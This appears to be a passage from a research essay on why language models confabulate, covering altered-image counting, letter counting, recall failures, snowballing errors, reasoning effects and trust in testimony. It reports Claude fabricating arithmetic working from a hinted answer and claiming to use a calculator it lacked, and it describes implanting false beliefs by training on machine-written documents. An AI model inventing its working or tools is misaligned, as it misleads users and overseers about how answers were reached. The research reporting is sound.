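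Newer models still make this mistake. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6% and 62.1%. People scored 97.5% on them after seeing each for a few seconds, although that score uses the majority answer of 25 people per picture.

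The problem extends beyond novelty animals. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), two-thirds of GPT-5's answers about altered medical images matched what would be expected rather than what the images showed.

| Test | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on altered images | Answers on altered images that gave the expected thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, average of five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
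| Alzahrani and colleagues, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5, counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5, medical images | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

Much of the evidence the models miss is present inside them, so poor eyesight doesn't fully explain their errors. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into activations, and it was 95% accurate on the leg-counting images. Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention to the parts being counted was 35% higher in one model and 20% higher in another when the models answered correctly. Artificially increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although it added no information.

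The sight of a familiar subject seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word was not the trigger. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, but this raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8.

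These errors are perceptual in the functional sense. The model gets its input wrong, usually without explicit reasoning, and clearer input helps at least somewhat. Most of the errors resemble illusions, since the object is there. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part from an object, the models reported the usual number of parts 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the researchers added one. Reporting a leg that is not there is closer to what philosophers call a hallucination.

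### Letters the model never receives

Text models have a perceptual limitation of their own. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it received the word as a few tokens rather than eight letters. To count letters, a model must have learned from other text how its tokens are spelled. It is like someone who hears a word and has to say how many letters it has, and who may get the number wrong even after hearing the word correctly.

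Miscounting letters is therefore a poor example of misreading, though the error does come from the form in which the input arrives. The remedy also fits the perceptual diagnosis, because the model in effect produces a clearer version of its own input. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counts these letters reliably. It first spells out the word, so the letters appear separately in the text, where it can count them.

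The evidence suggests that splitting a name into tokens does not make it hard to recognise, so this probably does not explain why models invent facts about people. The two smaller Bielik models split the famous athletes' names into an average of 3.2 tokens and the two larger ones into 6.2, yet all four had a nearly perfect familiarity signal. Spelling can affect recognition. The extra letter in "Michael Joordan" made a famous name look unknown, but an error in that direction should make a model more likely to decline to answer, not more likely to invent facts.

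### Perception as controlled hallucination

Predictive processing, one theory of perception, would make the comparison with language models much closer. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatches to correct its predictions. On this view, a person sees the brain's best guess, constrained by the senses, which is why some neuroscientists call ordinary perception "controlled hallucination".

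Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, sets this theory beside next-token prediction. It is a theoretical comparison and reports no experiment. In the usual mathematical form, the brain weighs each hypothesis *H* about the world by how well it explains the sensory data *D* and by how probable it was beforehand:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

A strong enough prior expectation P(H) can outweigh the evidence. Suppose that four-legged dogs are 1,000 times as common as five-legged ones in someone's experience, and that a glimpse of a dog favours five legs by 100 to 1. The best guess is still that the dog has four legs, by odds of 10 to 1.

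This describes the errors with pictures well. It explains why the wrong answers are usually the expected ones, and why hiding the familiar subject or strengthening attention to the evidence helps. It does not explain why people do so much better, since they also expect rabbits to have two ears. People seem to give clear visual evidence more weight than these models do.

It fits factual questions less well. A photograph of a dog contains evidence about its legs, but a question about Kalai's thesis contains almost no evidence about its title. The data can't correct the guess, so the guess comes entirely from expectation. Barros describes what is probably the closest human parallel, Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing sight see images that the visual cortex produces for lack of input. The use of "hallucination" in computing has a similar history. Von Csefalvay, in *Just noise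 in the neurons*, traces it to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on enlarging pictures of faces, where the program has to supply detail that the original picture lacks.

One weakness of the parallel is that Charles Bonnet syndrome follows a loss of vision, whereas a text model answering from memory never perceived the thesis at all. Predictive processing also treats much of thought, including memory and inference, as prediction. That may be correct, but it means we can't use the theory to identify which of these processes went wrong. Barros suggests that models lack an internal check like human self-doubt, which seems too strong, because familiarity features can make Gemma and Claude decline to answer.

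### Is false familiarity a misperception?

If a model takes an invented name for a real person's, "misperception" seems a fair word, because the model has misclassified something in the prompt, much as people mistake a stranger for a friend. This probably happens sometimes. In the largest model of each of four families, Brzezinka's probes separated real from invented names with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, which leaves room for mistakes. But the Bielik results suggest that misperception can't be the main cause of those models' errors.

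The Karpathy error is different because Claude misclassified nothing in the prompt. It recognised the name correctly and picked a paper from the right field. But it misjudged its own knowledge by treating familiarity with Karpathy as a sign that it could name one of his papers.

People make the same mistake. Psychologists call the sense that you could produce an answer a "feeling of knowing". Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed in 1992 that this feeling can depend on how familiar the question is. Their participants had to decide quickly whether they could recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. Practice with a pair of numbers made them more inclined to think they could recall the answer, even when the problem combined those numbers with a different operation. They had read the numbers correctly, so misperception does not explain their mistake.

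A defender of the perceptual diagnosis could reply that this feeling is a kind of inward perception. Sloan (2025), in *knowledge and memory*, describes considering some functions that Claude had invented for the programming language Ruby and finding "no record of ever learning them". Sloan calls this sense "a wild sort of proprioception", after the sense by which people know where their limbs are. The comparison is apt, but a defender who relies on it gives up the original claim. If the model misperceives its own store of knowledge, the error is one of monitoring, and a clearer question won't correct it. Adding "the deep learning researcher" after Karpathy's name should make the error more likely, if it has any effect, because it makes the subject more familiar without supplying a paper.

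A model can also recognize a word that it fails to recall. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the words. Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, although it reliably picked the right word from a list of four. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts, but it failed in all of a further 20 without that hint.

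For English words that the models had failed to produce, giving the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with simply trying again. Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the models were retrieving the word or searching for one that fit both the definition and the letter. Either way, the hint helps the model find the answer without changing the definition, as the memory diagnosis predicts.

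Whether a model declines when it can't find the answer is a separate question, which *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines. Semantic illusions, such as the question about Moses and the ark, also raise a separate question. Familiarity with a subject seems to make declining harder to teach. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those unconnected to anything it has stored about the subject. After refusal training, a model declined only 33% of test questions associated with the first kind of error. The activations behind these errors varied from subject to subject, so the training had no common pattern to use. Activations for the unconnected errors were more uniform, which should make refusal easier to learn.

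## Does the model reason badly from what it knows?

Claude's answer about Karpathy looks like the end of a short chain of reasoning: Karpathy works on deep learning, this is a famous deep learning paper, so Karpathy may well have written it. Many confabulations look like this, which suggests that the model reasons badly. But a model could reach such an answer either by combining the facts it needs wrongly, or by lacking the fact and inferring a likely value from similar cases, much as a person might guess that a stranger called Giuseppe was born in Italy. Better reasoning should correct a faulty combination, but it isn't obvious that the guess involves any bad reasoning.

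### When a common association outweighs the question

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. They surely have the information that car washes are for cars. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that short distances appear with walking so often in training text that "50 metres" influences the answer more than "car wash" does.

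In their theory, a prompt activates several paths. Each path starts from a cue, such as the distance, and leads through an associated task, such as choosing how to travel, to an answer. An answer's probability is a weighted sum over the paths, and paths that were common in training get more weight. For one correct path and one misleading shortcut, they derive this inequality:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

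In this equation, *z* is the prompt, *k* is a cue and *t* is a task. An asterisk marks the correct path and its answer *y**, and a subscript *s* marks the shortcut and its answer *yₛ*. The first fraction on the right compares how common the two paths were in training. The second compares the probability each path gives its own answer. If the shortcut was 9 times as common and gives its answer a probability of 0.9, while the correct path gives its own 0.8, the result is 9 × 0.9/0.8, or about 10, so the model is about ten times as likely to recommend walking as driving.

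The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more common path and assume that it favours its answer at least as strongly as the correct path does, so neither fraction can be below 1. They also assume that once the prompt has made both answers candidates, nothing else in it changes how likely one is relative to the other. But the question is whether the model uses the prompt properly. The theorem describes how a model would err if it relied on frequency, but does not show that any model does so.

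Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits cues that rarely occur together in training text, so the model has not learned which one matters when they conflict. They also give a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to some factor *B*. The shortcut is then guaranteed to outweigh the correct path only if its frequency advantage exceeds *B*². A prompt that tripled the weight of the correct path and cut the shortcut's to a third would cancel a 9 to 1 advantage. It seems plausible that the words "car wash" could have that much effect.

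### Testing models on facts they know

To see whether models make such errors when they know the relevant facts, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had won the prize.

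| Model | Reasoning setting | Errors given only the two names | Errors given both scientists' profiles | Errors when both separate answers were right | Share of errors made despite two right separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
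| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Ignorance explains few of these errors. No model got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors, and in most settings the models got both right in over half of their errors. These figures somewhat overstate what the models knew, because a model that answered yes or no at random would get both questions right a quarter of the time. Gemini's low error rates also call for some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

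Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors. If the models already had the premises and were reasoning badly from them, repeating the premises should have helped little. A more natural explanation is that the models could recall the deciding fact when asked about it directly but often failed to recall it while comparing two similar people, which would be closer to a failure of memory. Hu and colleagues partly concede this by calling it "task-retrieval bias".

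Hu and colleagues' claim about frequency is also hard to check because they had no access to the training data. Instead, they scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at the high setting got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a specific association, such as that between a scientist and an award, rather than fame itself.

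Other work gives this some support. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared three measures of popularity and found that models' accuracy depended most on how often the subject of the question and the right answer occur together. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the error rate rises by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the competing fact's popularity relative to the correct one.

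Hu and colleagues' other test is better evidence of bad reasoning because each prompt contains everything the model needs except common sense. The test consists of 500 everyday choices, each with a tempting wrong option. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek, without reasoning, on 36.4%. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The errors are also bad advice rather than invented facts, so they are an imperfect guide to confabulation.

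### From river to money

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) looked for the point inside a model at which a common association takes over. At each layer, they found the vocabulary words that best matched the activations from which the model computes its next word. For each of those words, they replaced the part of the prompt that most supported it and measured how much less probable the other words became. This gave them a map of the concepts active at each layer and the links between them.

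One of their prompts contained the word "bank", with "river" to show which kind was meant. In layer 15 of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the map centred on words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27 it centred on "money" and "finance", and the model answered as though the bank were a financial one. This is roughly what an inferential error should look like inside a model. The river sense came first and the financial sense replaced it, whereas if the model had misread "bank", the financial sense should have dominated from the start. In another case, a prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model's most probable answer was Elon Musk.

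Bhatia and colleagues also computed how much of the match at each layer goes to concepts that fit the context. At the final layer, this score had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. But the model computes its next word from those same final activations, so a low score there may be little more than the wrong answer in another form. The drift in earlier layers is more informative, though the evidence comes from deliberately ambiguous prompts and four models with at most about a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

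### Errors that build on errors

A model's own words become part of the text it continues, so an early error can become a premise for later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that, on certain questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often chose a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to avoid most of these errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with a false continuation.

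*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured snowballing in long answers by comparing two risks:

RR = P(this claim is unsupported | the last one was unsupported) / P(this claim is unsupported | the last one was supported)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the previous claim made no difference. Across models of the Qwen3 family, the ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of this effect is because models know some topics better than others, so errors cluster in answers on unfamiliar topics. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the model knew at least something, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. Neighbouring claims may still go wrong together because they concern the same obscure detail. A higher ratio also doesn't mean that larger models make more errors, since the ratio rises if they err less often after a supported claim.

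Snowballing explains how errors multiply but not where the first one comes from. The later steps may be good reasoning from a false premise.

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude's answer about Karpathy also found it reasoning backwards from a suggested answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude cannot compute that cosine directly. The tracing showed that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, although its written working seemed to derive the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to give 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, its working led to that one instead.

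When no answer was suggested, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the tracing showed no sign of any calculation. By contrast, it did compute the square root of 0.64, and suggesting a wrong answer didn't change its result. So Claude reasoned properly when it could do the calculation and made up the working when it could not. Its division of 4 by 5 was correct, but it mistakenly treated the conclusion as a premise. A reader could not have seen this by checking the written steps, so such steps are poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

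### Does longer reasoning reduce factual errors?

If models confabulate because they reason badly, giving them more time to reason should help. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this on 14 models between June 2025 and March 2026, without access to search. One test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The table shows what happened on SimpleQA when they switched reasoning on. Where the right and wrong answers don't add up to 100%, the rest are mostly questions the model declined to answer.

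| Model | Right, reasoning off or minimal | Right, reasoning on | Wrong, reasoning off or minimal | Wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

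Reasoning raised accuracy in four of the six models, but two of those four also gave more wrong answers. It helped more on questions that combine facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy on a set of these questions rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, although with minimal reasoning it had declined to answer three-quarters of them.

Once reasoning was on, more of it usually did little to improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. With more reasoning, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The share dropped for two models, Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model.

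Most of these changes reflect how often the models attempted an answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at the lower setting. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined in 93% of cases and answered correctly in 7%.

More reasoning also had mixed effects on the newer models that Hu and colleagues tested. It cut errors on the scientist questions by about three-quarters for Claude and DeepSeek but only slightly for GPT-5.2, and Gemini made slightly more errors.

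Even where reasoning does help, that doesn't prove the original error was inferential. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps with simple questions that have no steps to work through. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts, leaving out any that disclosed the answer, it kept most of the benefit without reasoning. The final answer was more likely to be false when the recalled facts were false.

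Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, the model had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

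Step-by-step reasoning is therefore less useful for diagnosis than it first appears. It should correct bad inferences, but it also jogs the memory.

### Is it bad reasoning to guess from similar cases?

If training left no trace of a fact, no amount of reasoning will recover it. Zhao and colleagues give a lower limit on the chance of failing to give the right answer, whether by answering wrongly or by declining:

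P(no right answer) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Here *m* is the number of equally likely answers and *I* is the information that the trained model contains about the right one. For a birthday about which the model has no information, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. (The formula is generous, since blind guessing fails 99.7% of the time.)

Such a model can only guess or decline, and frequency is often a sensible basis for a guess. Suppose that 60% of a country's chemists trained at its one large university and the rest at small ones. The best guess about an unfamiliar chemist is the large university, which will be right six times out of ten. Whenever that guess is wrong, the true university is a less popular one. *Popular but Wrong* found a similar pattern in real models, whose wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones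 or more closely associated with the subject. Sensible guessing would also produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the models are biased.

Relying on frequency is a mistake when the model has better evidence. The prompt about Elon Ganor contained details that should have counted against Musk, and the words "car wash" should have settled the question about driving. When the model guesses a birthday it doesn't know, it has no better evidence to ignore, so the guess isn't the same kind of mistake.

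DeepSeek-V3's three different answers about Kalai's birthday suggest that it had not settled on any one date. We would expect such answers if its probabilities were spread over many dates and the software had to pick one each time. This counts against the objection that the model reasons badly by concluding "the birthday is 3 July" when its evidence supports only "it could be any day". Its estimate may have been reasonable, but it stated a guess as fact, which scoring that rewards guessing encourages models to do.

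Reasoning can turn a tentative guess into an unjustified belief. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour. It declined to answer after little reasoning, but when it reasoned more, it began with "maybe in 2005", invented support such as a CV it could not see, and became "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. It had gained no evidence along the way, so its increased confidence was an inferential error even if the original guess was not.

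How often a model guesses because it lacks the fact depends on the model and the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* grouped Llama-3-8B's answers by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were errors unconnected to anything the model had stored about the subject, and only 1% were errors that drew on its stored associations, the kind that could come from misusing knowledge. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so unconnected errors were still more than twice as common.

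Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and the best recent models have far fewer gaps in their knowledge, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that when those models get such a fact wrong, they have usually stored it but failed to recall it. They are less likely to have stored the title of a little-known dissertation, and without it they can only guess or decline.

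## Does the model repeat falsehoods it was told?

A model can give some false answers without guessing, because people have already written them down. Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* cites a study of large text collections in which the myth that humans use 10% of their brain appeared much more often than the truth. A model that repeats the myth may have accurately learned what was in its training text, without misreading the question or reasoning badly.

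Language models learn almost entirely from what people wrote, so bad testimony could explain many of their errors. But it can explain a particular false answer only if training resembles taking someone's word and someone stated the falsehood before the model did.

### Is training a kind of trust?

People depend on testimony too. Most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, but they disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker.

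Hume thought that trust in testimony rests on experience. Witnesses' reports have usually matched the facts, so a hearer infers that the next one probably will too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes this kind of view, reductionism, as treating testimony like inference and placing a fairly heavy burden on the hearer. That burden may be too heavy, since most people know their own date of birth only from their parents and a birth certificate, both of which are testimony.

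Anti-reductionists treat testimony more like perception or memory, which people trust without first proving it reliable. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In Burge's view, this entitlement doesn't depend on experience, because an intelligible message indicates a rational source, and rational sources tend towards truth.

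Pretraining looks more like default trust, since it makes each passage more probable regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true. Reductionists demand reasons for trusting testimony that don't themselves rest on testimony. A model trained only on text probably couldn't meet this demand, because it can check a document only against other documents.

The resemblance is incomplete, because a model can learn to predict a text without accepting it. Training text includes novels, satire and quotations that the writer goes on to refute. A model could learn to continue a flat-earth forum convincingly and still answer geography questions correctly. A model that ignored signs that a speaker is unreliable would be gullible by Burge's standard as well as Hume's.

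### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. A false answer is called an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it probable. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

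Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. We would expect this if confabulation is an error of testimony, since a model that learns its training text better also learns the myths in it better.

Larger models may have done worse for other reasons. Lin and colleagues produced about half of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test may have exploited unrelated weaknesses of large models. But larger models did better on trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so awkward wording can't fully explain the result. The scoring also favoured small models, because it counted "No comment" and true but useless answers as truthful. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which removes that advantage.

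The trend has since reversed. According to *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, models become more truthful as they get larger and as developers fine-tune them for accuracy. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 on TruthfulQA, but it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents, so the score isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 58%.

The myths are presumably still in the training text, so the models have probably changed in which human statements they repeat. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* suggests that a model answering without explicit reasoning draws on human answers that are relevant to the question and resemble the sources that gave truthful answers during fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning partly teaches a model which sources to repeat, and that kind of remedy should work for errors of testimony.

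Testimony can also go out of date. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied questions about who holds a position. Four models sometimes gave an outdated answer even though the researchers could show that they had also learned the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases.

### Training on invented documents

TruthfulQA can't show what text a particular model was trained on. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) controlled the training text by having another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all supported one false claim. One set of documents asserted that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers continued training Llama 3.3 70B on the documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did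 this for each of 24 claims, which ranged from plausible news to a false law of gravity.

The trained models mostly applied the claims in related tasks, which for the cake claim included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually stood by the more plausible claims even when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false, or when a second model argued with them over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, which the researchers trained on six of the claims. This makes sense if the fault lies in a premise rather than the reasoning.

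Models were less consistent in accepting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) and used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing the claim, it identified the claim as false.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, looking for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up on that, so detecting a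 falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model doubts it.

A plausible falsehood can therefore end up stored much like a fact, as the testimonial diagnosis predicts. The more probable a claim was to a model before training, the better the training worked. Hume advised judging reports of miracles by weighing the improbability of the event against the reliability of the witness, and the models seem to have done something like the first part, taking improbability into account.

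It is less certain whether the trained models believed the claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such a model may be playing a role, or may hold the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the trained models with one instructed to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the trained models held up better.

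*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop a model that learned reward hacking from misbehaving more widely, but it did not. The documents' message was partly about values, though, while Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims.

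### Learning whom to trust

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it matters who makes the claim. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody in particular, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with the rest of the invented story.

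However, models can learn to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers that used them. The training text also included definitions of the aliases, such as one equating "xyz" with Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that fitted the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

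The researchers then trained the model on new definitions alone. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, even though distinguishing the tags had not improved its performance during that second stage of training. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

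This is closer to Hume's kind of trust, which depends on a speaker's record, and it has the same weakness. In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag was right most of the time instead of always, and the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. One unexplained result is that when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one.

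These findings needn't conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues. The tags were the only clue to reliability, and the training text repeatedly showed which tag to trust. An institution's name is a weaker clue, and all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so there was no competing claim for a more reliable source to support.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A retrieved page or a user's remark is testimony in a more familiar sense, because it comes from an identifiable speaker and may contradict what the model has stored. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a figure, usually a false one, and asked again.

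A model that weighs its sources should change its answer more in response to a reliable outlet. The correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03. The correlation with popularity was slightly higher, at 0.07.

GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when given a false figure, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. But newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. When models started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth about as often as towards it.

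The models did have some information about the outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate the outlets' reliability first, the models' ratings correlated with published ones at 0.41, and their changes of answer then followed their own ratings moderately well. The models don't seem to use this information much unless asked for it. They also made the best use of outside figures on subjects they already answered well, which weakens the hope that retrieval will fill the gaps in their knowledge.

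A source's track record might be more useful to a model than an outlet's name. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models used a history of earlier exchanges to calibrate their trust in other models.

A claim of expertise can be very persuasive to a model. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a sentence saying that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to that option.

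| Model | "A subject expert" | "Most people" | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Some of this switching is reasonable. Suppose the model and the source make mistakes independently, and each is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options when it makes one. The model should then switch if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 70% sure should defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, but not to one that is right half the time.

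Gemma's answers fit this pattern fairly well and Claude's less closely, but Qwen switched answers about as often for a bad source as for a good one. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the numbers, perhaps because it was confident in its answers. Without hints, the models got only about half of the questions right, so some of the answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could.

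Small models can be swayed by worthless testimony even when they do reason. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three such models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was correct. Over most of the range of starting probabilities, each hint had a roughly constant average effect on the log-odds of that option (the logarithm of the probability that it is chosen divided by the probability that it isn't):

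log-odds with hint ≈ log-odds without hint + αₛ + η

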